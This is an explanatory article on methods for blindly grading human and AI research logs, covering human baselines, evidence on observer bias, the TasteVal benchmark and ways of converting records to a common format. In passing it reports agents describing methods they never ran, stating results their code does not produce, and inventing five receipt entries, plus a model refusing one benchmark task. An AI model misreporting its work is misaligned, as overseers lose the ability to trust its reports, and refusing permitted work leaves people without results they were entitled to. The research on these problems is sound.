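# Blinded grading of mixed human and AI research logs

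## What blinded grading of mixed research logs is and what it is for

Blinded grading of mixed research logs is a method for comparing how well human researchers and AI agents make decisions during research. People and agents attempt the same tasks, the study's organisers collect a record of each attempt, and graders score the records without knowing whether a person or an agent produced them.

An AI research agent is a program that uses a language model to plan experiments, write and run the code for them, and choose what to do next from the output, sometimes working on its own for days. A research log, which many papers call a trajectory, is a chronological record of the plans, experiments, results, and decisions to continue, change or stop in one attempt. Graders, who may be experts or AI models, read the log to assess research judgment, which is how well a researcher decides what to try,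 what a result shows and when to abandon a line of work. Research judgment is different from skill in carrying out the work, since an agent can write faultless code for an experiment that was not worth running.

### One decision in one log

Suppose an agent is testing whether a small language model learns arithmetic better when its training examples run from easy to hard. The agent trains one model on sorted examples and another on shuffled examples, then tests them on different sets of 200 problems. The model trained on shuffled examples gets 42 wrong, and the other gets 45 wrong. The agent writes in its log that sorting does not help and drops the hypothesis for another idea. An expert then rates how good that decision was on a scale from 1 to 5.

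The results are too uncertain to support the agent's claim that sorting does not help. The error rates are 21% and 22.5%, and the standard error of the 1.5-percentage-point gap is about 4 points. A rough 95% interval runs from sorting being almost 10 points worse to more than 6 points better, and it leaves out random variation between training runs, since each model was trained only once. The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, if a second run would have used half the remaining computing budget and a more promising idea was waiting, a sensible researcher might also have moved on, but without writing that sorting does not help. The grader weighs all this and gives a 3.

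The example is invented, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this behaviour. In its unblinded "shadow evaluations", agents dismissed hypotheses after tests on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets.

### Why the score needs a human baseline

We can't tell from that 3 alone whether the agent has a weakness. The grader may be strict and give nobody more than a 3. Competent people may also give up early on tasks of this sort. Or the grader may know that sorting does help, and so find a decision premature that looked reasonable at the time.

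An agent's score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, which is the set of scores that human researchers receive from the same graders on the same tasks. If an agent scores 3 for a decision and the humans average 3.1, the agent's decision is ordinary. If the humans average 4.4, the decision is poor by the standard of the people the agent might replace. The graders' strictness and hindsight still affect the scores, but they affect those of both groups.

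Good human work does not always get full marks. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Code review is similar. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed software maintainers human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. An agent's baseline-adjusted score is its own score divided by the score that human work received from the same graders, so an agent with a 34% approval rate would get 50%.

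### Why grade the log and not the paper

If the agent in the example wrote a paper, it might report in one line that sorted training brought no benefit, or leave the idea out. Either way, readers could not judge the decision. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts catalogued failures by reading complete agent records (execution logs, code, reports and data files), and an AI judge then used the catalogue to assess 800 logs. Many of the failures are not visible in the final report. An agent may describe a method it never ran, or state a result that its own code does not produce, and only someone who compares the report with the log will notice.

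Finished papers also don't show failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

Logs are harder to grade, however. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found contradictions between code and report easier to settle than failures in how an agent reflected on its work and adapted, so it reports its findings about depth of thought and adaptability with lower confidence. Like those failures, research judgment is hard to grade. The human baseline is more necessary because graders will be very uncertain.

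### What blinding does

Blinding means withholding a log's source (human or AI system) from the grader. One purpose is to remove the label effect, which is the change in score that results from telling a grader that the same work came from an AI rather than a human. The effect can go in either direction. A grader who distrusts AI may see carelessness when an agent stops early but experience when a colleague does the same, and a grader who is enthusiastic about AI may do the reverse.

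Blinding also holds human and AI work to one standard. Without it, even an unprejudiced grader might be impressed that an agent thought of a control experiment, but take the same experiment for granted from a doctoral student. A 4 for the agent and a 4 for the student would then mean different things, and the student's score could not serve as a baseline. The organisers therefore combine the human and AI logs into a mixed pool, which graders receive in random order without being told the source of each log.

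Hiding only which AI agent did the work is a weaker precaution than hiding whether a human or an AI did it. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists graded three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, in random order and without knowing which of three agents had written each. This protects the comparison between agents, but the scientists knew that AI had written all three papers, so any allowance they made for AI work would have affected every score.

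### The evidence from medicine

Clinical trials are the best-studied case of assessors having information that could bias their judgments. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which one assessor knew the patients' treatment and another, judging the same outcome, did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required personal judgment.

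For each trial, the reviewers calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the treatment group divided by the odds of failure in the control group. A lower odds ratio means a more effective treatment. They calculated it once from the verdicts of assessors who knew the treatment and once from the verdicts of blinded assessors, then divided the first result by the second. The pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

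The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reversing the verdict on a median of 3% would have removed the difference between their results. An invented trial with 100 treated patients and 100 controls shows how so few verdicts can matter. The blinded assessor counts 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls, so the odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. If the other assessor counts six of the treated failures as successes and agrees on everyone else, the odds ratio becomes (34/66) ÷ (50/50), or 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by 0.67 gives about 0.77, so changing six of the 200 verdicts exaggerates the odds ratio by 23%.

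The changes bias the comparison because they favor one group more than the other. In the real trials, assessors who knew the treatment recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors did, by 35% in the treatment groups and 18% in the control groups. Graders of research logs could likewise agree on most decisions and still bias the comparison between humans and agents.

Hróbjartsson's group also reviewed other types of outcome, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the results together. On measurement scales, which are closer to a score from 1 to 5, unblinded assessment shifted the estimated effect by 0.23 standard deviations in the treatment's favour. For the time until an event occurred, the ratio was 0.73.

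The main challenge came partly from the same researchers, including Hróbjartsson. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) studied 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. It compared trials that had blinded assessors with other trials of the same question that did not. In the 46 meta-analyses with subjective, observer-reported outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. Bias did not clearly increase as outcomes became more subjective. A later cohort study, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024), found a ratio of 1.00 for drug harms across 858 trials.

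These null results deserve weight, but both rest on comparisons between trials, which differ in more than their blinding. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues note that trials with loose control over treatment might be less likely to use blinding and also find smaller benefits, which could hide a bias. Comparisons within a trial avoid most of this problem, but few trials have two sets of assessors, and nobody knows how typical those few are.

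*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of both designs. For yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled ratio from within-trial comparisons was 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), a smaller bias than Hróbjartsson and colleagues had found. Pitre and colleagues had moderate certainty that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits, and described the effect of blinding in general as modest.

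Comparisons within trials are the better guide for research logs, because a study can likewise show the same log to some graders with its source and to others without. These comparisons are a good reason to blind graders, but they can't be used to correct unblinded scores, since the ratios in the 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. The bias in medicine also tends to favour the new treatment, while graders of AI logs may want the AI to do well or badly.

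### The procedure from task to analysis

The organisers first choose tasks whose answers nobody can look up. If an answer has already been published, an agent may have seen it in training, and graders will mistake recall for judgment. Human researchers and agents then attempt the tasks with the same instructions, tools and budgets. Unequal budgets would spoil the comparison because they change which decision is right. Someone with one afternoon has a better reason to drop a hypothesis after one run than an agent with a week.

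Research logs can be wrong about what was done. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that 68% of 2,334 public records from an airline customer-service benchmark list actions that the agent never took. To calculate a score, the benchmark's software replays the correct actions through the function that logs the agent's actions, which adds them to the same list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete correct sequence. An expert reading such a log would credit the agent with actions that the grading software added. Human records are more likely to leave things out, since people do not write down every idea they reject.

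The organisers next convert both kinds of record to the same layout and style. They have to change enough to hide typing habits, which alone would let graders recognise the source, but not so much that they lose the reasons for dropping the hypothesis. *Insights Generator* (2026) includes a small version of this step, in which twelve experts rated 23 findings from two AI systems, one at a time, in a shared format and without knowing the source.

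Then the organisers shuffle the logs, assign them to graders and collect scores against a rubric, a written description of what each score means. Grading can go wrong if graders reward a lucky result over a sound decision or recognise the work. For *HERA* (2026), an expert graded inferences, decisions and verdicts that a language model had extracted from an agent's sessions with quantum devices. He flagged none of his 151 items as recognised, but when he read whole sessions, he recognised the device from its measurement plots. He did not have to guess whether the source was human or AI, but a full log also contains more clues to that than an extract does.

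After scoring, each grader guesses the source of each log. The blinding index is the share of graders who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly, so 60% right and 40% wrong gives 0.2, and pure guessing gives about 0. The organisers calculate it separately for human and AI work because an average can hide a failure of blinding. Graders who called every log AI would score 1 on the AI logs and −1 on the human logs, and the average of zero would look like successful blinding. If either index is far from zero, the organisers need to estimate the label effect, which is how much a log's stated source changes its score. They can do this by showing copies of the same log to different graders under different labels, but the estimate is valid only if the graders believe the labels.

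The analysis compares agents with humans on each task and reports the baseline-adjusted score. Its weakness is usually the small number of people. Forty graded decisions from one researcher's log still describe only one researcher, and dividing by a baseline from a handful of researchers gives an unreliable score.

### Which steps published studies have carried out

Researchers have tried several of these steps, on different kinds of work.

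| Study | Work that experts examined | Steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Code changes by humans and AI | Source withheld; human baseline; baseline-adjusted score |
| *Into the Unknown* | Finished papers by three agents | Random order; identity of the agent withheld |
| *Insights Generator* | Findings from two AI systems' reports | Common format; source withheld |
| *HERA* | Claims from an agent's laboratory sessions, and whole sessions | Expert grading of decisions |
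| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Complete agent logs | Expert reading of full logs; check of agreement between readers |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Finished papers by agents | Unblinded grading by experts on the same question |

None of the six gave blinded graders a mixed pool of full research logs. METR came closest on blinding and the human baseline, but its reviewers graded finished code changes, which don't show most of the decisions behind them. The experts who read research logs read only logs from agents.

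## Giving human researchers the same tasks, tools and budgets

Study organisers can give people and agents similar conditions by matching wall-clock time, computing time, money, number of attempts, tools, prior reading and access to AI help. They can't match all of these at once, because people and agents use them at very different rates.

Suppose a researcher costs $120 an hour and an agent costs $4. If each gets $960, the researcher can work for 8 hours and the agent for 240. The agent could also split that time into 30 attempts and submit the best one. If each gets 8 hours instead, the agent spends $32, and readers learn little about what the agent could do with $960.

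Computing time for experiments is probably the most useful thing to match between people and agents when judging the decisions in their research logs. A badly chosen experiment wastes computing time whoever chose it, so equal amounts give both the same reason to choose carefully.

### An experiment with matched computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) matched computing time and tools more closely than most studies do. It measures "experimental research taste", meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them for a problem someone else has set. This covers most of research judgment, but not the choice of problem.

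The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch so that nobody could look up a solution. They keep the tasks secret but published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from an unfiltered pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu text, and testing an answer uses up computing time.

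The experts and the models describe each experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model) implements the experiment, runs it and reports the numbers. The coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. One monitoring program rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. Another checks the coding agent's reports for interpretations and suggestions, so that the agent's judgment does not affect the result.

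An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful processor (GPU) for AI work, or after 120 wall-clock hours, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so thinking while it is idle counts only towards the 120-hour limit, which no expert reached.

The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before the task, Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. During this time the experts saw only a high-level summary of the problem. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

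The table compares their conditions with those of Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models in the study.

| Condition | Experts | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing time | 40 H100 hours | 40 H100 hours |
| Limit on wall-clock time | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Coding agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Paid reading before the task | 4 to 16 hours | None |
| Tasks attempted | 8 | 7 (it refused one) |
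| Attempts per task | 3 on average, of which the best counts | 6, averaged |
| Average cost of an attempt | $9,123 | $282 |

### How the compute multiplier works

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker attempt's final score. They count the whole budget for the weaker attempt, and only the hours it took to reach that score for the stronger one.

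Scores can be scaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert's final result, after 40 hours, gets 1. A model that passes 1 after 20 hours then has a multiplier of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If a weaker model finishes its 40 hours at 0.6, a score the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

This rule can exaggerate the lead of whichever attempt finishes higher. If the expert in the first case reached 1 after 25 hours and made no further progress, the expert still counts as having used 40 hours, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 1.25.

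Jaffe and Sherburn then take the geometric mean of the multipliers, first over a model's attempts at a task and then over tasks. A model with a multiplier of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another gets √(8 × 0.5) = 2, whereas an ordinary average would give 4.25, which mostly reflects the first task.

Once a model has passed the expert's best score, a direct comparison shows how quickly the model reached that score but not how far it exceeded it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units. They estimate the conversion rate from models they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, which adds uncertainty.

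Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needs about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert gets in 40. Leaving out the refused task and scoring everyone on the other seven changes the multiplier only slightly, to 2.25. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. The next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but both intervals include 1, so the evidence that they outperform the experts is weak.

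The lead looks smaller if we compare final scores after equal computing time. Opus 5.5 then gets 1.14 times the best expert's score (1.01 to 1.31), with the naive solution's score subtracted from both. This measure is otherwise much like the baseline-adjusted score. The larger and smaller leads come from the same attempts. They differ so much because progress slows during an attempt, and a small final improvement can take many hours.

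### What stayed unequal

An expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as one by Opus 5.5. Most of the difference is salary, since the median expert worked 67 hours, which comes to about $8,000 at the experts' average rate of $119 an hour. Giving both the same amount of money would probably favour the models further. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rises from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried making the model generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. This raised the total cost by 53% and the multiplier by a factor of 1.38, though the interval for that factor (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, meaning no improvement.

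Both groups used the same coding agent, but they were not equally familiar with it. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per attempt by the best experts and 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10, which suggests that the experts were still learning how to instruct the agent. Rejections used no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. Rejections would matter more in a study of research logs, because a grader might mistake trouble with an unfamiliar tool for poor planning. A practice task before the real one would reduce this problem.

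A separate test checked whether the division of labour hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, so the arrangement seems to make little difference for that model. The experts had no such test. Some might have done better writing their own code, while others probably benefited from having an agent write it.

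The tasks also gave everyone a clear and quick measure of progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had attempted only the easier version, where they could see a score, so 0.54 is a lower limit on how well the model would do against experts working without one.

Researchers in TasteVal must use the entire GPU budget. This keeps the budgets equal and prevents anyone from giving up early, but it removes the decision about when to stop the project. To grade that decision as part of research judgment, organisers would need to set a maximum budget instead and let people and agents stop when they think further work is not worthwhile.

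### How experts and models treated noise

The transcripts show a difference in judgment that the compute multiplier does not reflect. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in random seed. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

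Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually changed one thing at a time. The best expert attempts proposed about 49 experiments on average and Fable 5.1 proposed 24, though each of the model's could contain several runs. The model seldom cancelled an experiment for any reason other than a bug.

This evidence is less systematic than the multiplier, since it depends on which transcripts the reviewers chose and how they read them. Still, it is a good reason to grade logs as well as results. Fable 5.1 did about as well as the best experts or better, despite giving less attention to noise. One reason may be that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little scoring noise, so neglecting it did less harm than it would elsewhere.

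An AI judge classified 540 of the models' submissions by how far they departed from published methods, and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. A budget of forty hours on one GPU mostly tests how well people and models choose among known ideas, and a different budget might test a different kind of judgment.

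### The best expert or the average expert

Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with the best expert attempt on each task. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task had three attempts on average. The best of three attempts will usually be well above average even if the experts are equally able, because some attempts go better than others.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of two attempts is 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. For three attempts it is 3/(2√π), or 0.85.

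An agent can rank above the average expert but below the best of three. Suppose experts' logs get an average grade of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an agent's logs average 3.9. The agent is 0.3 ahead of the average expert, but about 0.4 behind the best of three experts, who would get about 4.3.

Some models in TasteVal could also score below the best expert but above the average one, because performance varied widely between experts. If the standard deviation between experts were 20% of the best expert's score (an invented figure), the average expert would score 0.83 times as much as the best. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scores 0.92 relative to the best expert, so it would score 0.92 ÷ 0.83 = 1.11 relative to the average one. Opus 5.5 would go from 1.14 to 1.37.

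The models' results are averages over six attempts, so the comparison is between a typical model attempt and the best human one. This makes Opus 5.5's lead more convincing, and it means that a model with a multiplier a little below 1 may already do better than a typical expert. The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 does not account for the choice of the best human attempt as the baseline, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' attempts but kept each task's expert results fixed.

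Studies of research logs should generally compare the average scores of human and agent logs. Organisers interested in the best work can instead compare the best of three human logs with the best of three agent logs, but they should use one group of graders to pick the best log and another to score it. Otherwise the best log's score will partly reflect how generous its graders happened to be.

### Short and long budgets

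The time budget can change whether humans or AI agents score higher. The best-known example is RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research engineering tasks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

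Testing only one of these budgets would have given a misleading picture of the other. The two-hour budget favoured whoever could get working code quickly. With more time, people could learn from early experiments and change their approach, so the longer budget was a better test of research judgment.

Agents have since become better at using long budgets. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, stopped improving after about nine hours. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their chosen submission after 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

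Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated their results as if the budget had been smaller. The multiplier of Opus 5.5 stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 GPU hours, so the experts show no sign of catching up. On the four tasks where they plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 consistently scored higher than the experts for less money.

The RE-Bench reversal therefore no longer describes the best agents, at least for tasks with clear scores and budgets of up to 40 GPU hours. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Results may still differ for projects that take a person several months. The lesson for study design still holds, and recording scores throughout each attempt is an easy way for organisers to compare people and agents at several budgets.

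### When only the agents can test their ideas

Other recent comparisons have matched human and AI conditions much less closely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults in the study.

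The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. They specified what the training should optimise, where the data should come from and how to produce it, but they could not run anything. Chen and colleagues implemented each accepted idea and trained it with three random seeds. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, tested one method after another and saw the scores of every method their team had tried. A team typically had about 150 scored methods to choose from.

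The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Comparing that time with the researchers' eight hours is misleading, because five agents worked at once and had feedback from earlier tests. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas. METR also cautions that the people and agents in its comparison of code changes worked under unequal conditions.

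Spending was closer to equal. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, so one idea cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus GPU time. For roughly the same money, a researcher produced one untested proposal, while the agents ran a long search. The study is good evidence that the search is worth the money, but it can't show whether agents judge research ideas better than people do.

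Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attempts also inflated the agents' result. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The human researchers also submitted their best idea for each fault, but they chose it from only about four.

A fairer test of judgment would compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first proposals, made before the agents had seen any scores. Or it could give the researchers GPU time and their own coding agent, as in TasteVal.

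Some studies compare agents with published research instead of recruiting human researchers. Garikaparthi and colleagues took the code behind five well-regarded papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's main method and asked agents to devise their own. They then divided the agent's score by the published method's score. The GPT-5 agent beat the older methods included with the code in only 1 of 15 attempts, but in that attempt it also beat the published method.

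Using published methods as the human comparison saves the cost of recruiting experts, but the conditions differ greatly. The agents had 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20, while the papers' authors had no such limits. Selection also favors the human side, because authors publish the methods that worked, and Garikaparthi and colleagues chose from 1,387 papers that conferences had already singled out for praise. Above all, a published method comes without a log of the authors' decisions, so graders would have nothing to compare with the agent's log.

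### Recruiting the researchers

The choice of researchers can matter as much as the budget. In Chen and colleagues' study, all 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. A second expert reviewed each submission and could correct it, request changes or reject it. Chen and colleagues still warn that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, and that people at leading AI companies may have more incentive, time and resources to develop good ideas.

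The right group to recruit depends on the claim being tested. If a company wants to know whether an agent could replace its junior researchers, junior researchers are the right baseline. To test whether agents have better judgment than experts, the organisers should recruit experts and explain how they chose them. Reviewing and correcting human submissions also changes the baseline, since the result is no longer one person's work. If the organisers screen out careless human attempts, they should apply the same rule to the agents.

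Motivation is harder to control. An hourly rate pays the same for careful and careless decisions. A bonus for a high final score on the task would encourage effort, but it might also encourage gambles that a sensible researcher would avoid. A bonus based on the graders' scores rewards good decisions, though it may lead people to justify them at greater length than usual. A modest bonus based on the grades, with a limit on how much participants write, seems the best compromise.

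Experts may also have already tried a task's central idea at work. They will then appear to have excellent judgment, as will an agent that saw the answer in training. Organisers can reveal the exact problem only at the start, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, and ask participants afterwards whether they had worked on it before.

Cost limits the number of human attempts. The 24 expert attempts in TasteVal cost $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total, and each task still had only three people on average. Different people attempted each task, so nobody can tell whether a group did poorly because its task was hard or because its members were weaker. Having each person attempt several shorter tasks would help to separate these explanations, but the study would then be testing shorter projects.

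Readers often can't check how well a study matched the conditions for its human and AI participants. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. Research tasks are much more complex, and a missing time limit would matter more there because eight hours and eighty can lead to different conclusions. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers who test AI models' chemical and biological capabilities should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A study of research logs should also report computing time, practice time and the number of attempts it discarded.

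### AI use by the human researchers

How much AI help to allow human researchers depends on the purpose of the baseline. Organisers need people who make their own decisions if they want to find out whether people or agents have better judgment, but they should let researchers use their usual AI tools when testing whether an agent would improve on current practice. The experts in TasteVal relied on AI for all their code but could not ask it what to try next. Chen and colleagues let researchers use AI assistants to search for papers and help write up an idea, as long as the concept was the researcher's own.

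Bans like these are hard to enforce when a person works for 67 hours. Chen and colleagues tracked how long participants worked and checked submissions for originality. Such checks can catch copied text but are less likely to catch someone who asks a chatbot for an idea and rewrites the answer.

Undisclosed AI use by the human participants makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose human decisions would get an average grade of 4 and the agent's decisions a 3. If the participants take a quarter of their decisions from a similar agent, the human average falls to 3.75 and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The gap would also shrink if the agent's decisions were better, because the help would raise the human average.

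Organisers can reduce the temptation to use a chatbot for routine work by providing an approved tool for coding and literature searches. They can also ask participants about AI use after the task and promise that an honest answer will not affect payment. They should supervise at least some participants or record their screens. A recording would also preserve decisions that participants forget to write down.

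## Turning human and agent records into logs that look alike

People and agents produce different records even when they have the same task and budget. A grader reading the raw files will probably know within a page whether a person or an agent did the work, so the organisers convert both kinds of record to a common format.

### What gives the source away

Timing is an obvious clue to who wrote a log, because people stop for lunch and sleep, while an agent's entries follow each other within seconds unless it is waiting for an experiment. People also misspell words and use private abbreviations. An agent's log is full of tool calls, which are commands in a fixed syntax that the software around the model carries out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also recommends tracking the agent's starting instructions and tool settings, which have no equivalent in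 a person's notes.

Human and agent logs also differ in the number and size of their steps. Software that records a person's screen may store every key press as an action, whereas an agent can write a whole file in one action. Agents also tend to write out their reasoning before they act, which people mostly don't do. Written reasoning is the hardest clue to remove because it is also some of the best evidence of judgment.

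Graders may still be able to tell human and AI logs apart after all of this is removed. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human-written ones, even though proposals lack cues such as tool calls and lunch breaks.

### A method for comparing human and agent records

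Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, turned screen recordings of people and logs of agents into comparable descriptions. They did this to compare the two, not to blind readers, so they did not test whether a reader could still recognise the source. Most of their steps would still be useful for blinding.

They collected 112 records of 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data, preparing a financial report and designing a logo. Three freelancers and four AI agents attempted each task. The conversion had six steps:

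1. A recording tool saved each person's mouse and keyboard actions, along with a screenshot at every action. This gave the human records the same two components as the agents' logs.
2. Wang and colleagues merged consecutive key presses, and consecutive scrolls, into single actions. They also turned two clicks within 0.1 seconds into a double click. The average human record shrank from 5,831 actions to 981.
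3. They split each record wherever the screen changed sharply, which they measured by averaging the squared differences between the pixels of consecutive screenshots. Zooming in on a page also changes the pixels, so a language model then merged neighbouring segments that belonged together.
4. The model described the goal of each segment in plain words. It then summarised groups of goals into broader ones, until a single goal covered the whole task.
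5. A model matched the steps of one record to those of another, and people corrected the matches.
6. A model checked whether the actions in each step fitted the stated goal and whether each step was distinct from its neighbours.

After the merging in step 2, human records were still 29 times as long as agent records, which averaged 33.8 steps. The goal labels did much more to make the records comparable. At their broadest level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps and almost always took them in the same order.

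The resemblance largely disappeared at the next level of detail, where the agents' steps had an alignment score of 34.9% with those of people who wrote programs for the task and 7.1% with those of people who used ordinary applications. A vague log format can therefore hide whether a person or an agent did the work, but it also hides the choices that graders are supposed to judge.

In the quality checks, actions fitted their goals in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps. Steps were distinct from their neighbours 83.8% of the time in human records and 98.1% in agent records. That 14-point difference would matter for blinding, because graders might learn that a record with overlapping steps usually comes from a person.

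The checks were also lenient. The same model wrote and checked the labels, and its instructions were to accept any step whose actions attempted to make progress towards the goal. Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.637 for goals and 0.781 for distinctness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they report that labels often just restated the user's instruction while the agent did something else. One label described a script to extract data from five receipts, so a grader who read only the labels would not have known that the agent had made up five entries.

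Three other features of the study limit how well its method applies to research logs. Wang and colleagues left out tasks whose main skill was decision-making. They had to infer two commercial agents' actions from the thoughts and screenshots those products display. Their published prompt for merging segments tests only whether two screens show the same software. Five experiments run in one terminal window could therefore be merged into a single step, so research logs need a different boundary, such as the start of each new experiment.

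### Four ways to reach a common format

Organisers can combine the methods in this table, and probably should.

| Method | What it hides | Evidence of judgment it can destroy | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete metadata | Clock times, names, tool-call syntax, unusual characters | How long someone pursued an idea before dropping it | List every change and read a sample against the originals |
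| Extract each decision with the evidence then available | Number and size of steps, choice of tools | Checks that nobody thought of making | Have two people extract the same log separately |
| Rewrite everything in one style | Wording, tone and length | How sure the researcher was | Plant flaws before rewriting and see if graders still find them |
| Have everyone work through one channel | Tools and layout, from the start | Habits that the channel does not allow | Compare work done with and without the channel |

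Deleting metadata is the safest of these methods because a program can apply the same rules to every record. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used fixed rules to remove web formatting and convert unusual characters to plain ones. The rules changed 46.2% of about 92,000 AI rewrites of scientific abstracts but only 17.1% of about 35,000 human abstracts, so the original characters alone gave some indication of whether a human or an AI had written a text.

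Even simple rules can damage a research log. One rule in that study turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, which would change a learning rate of 10⁻³ into 10−3. Deleting times also removes information graders need, since dropping an idea after one hour is different from dropping it after twenty. Organisers can replace clock times with the budget used so far, such as "12 of 40 GPU hours", which hides when someone took breaks but keeps the information graders need to judge the decision.

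### Extracting decisions

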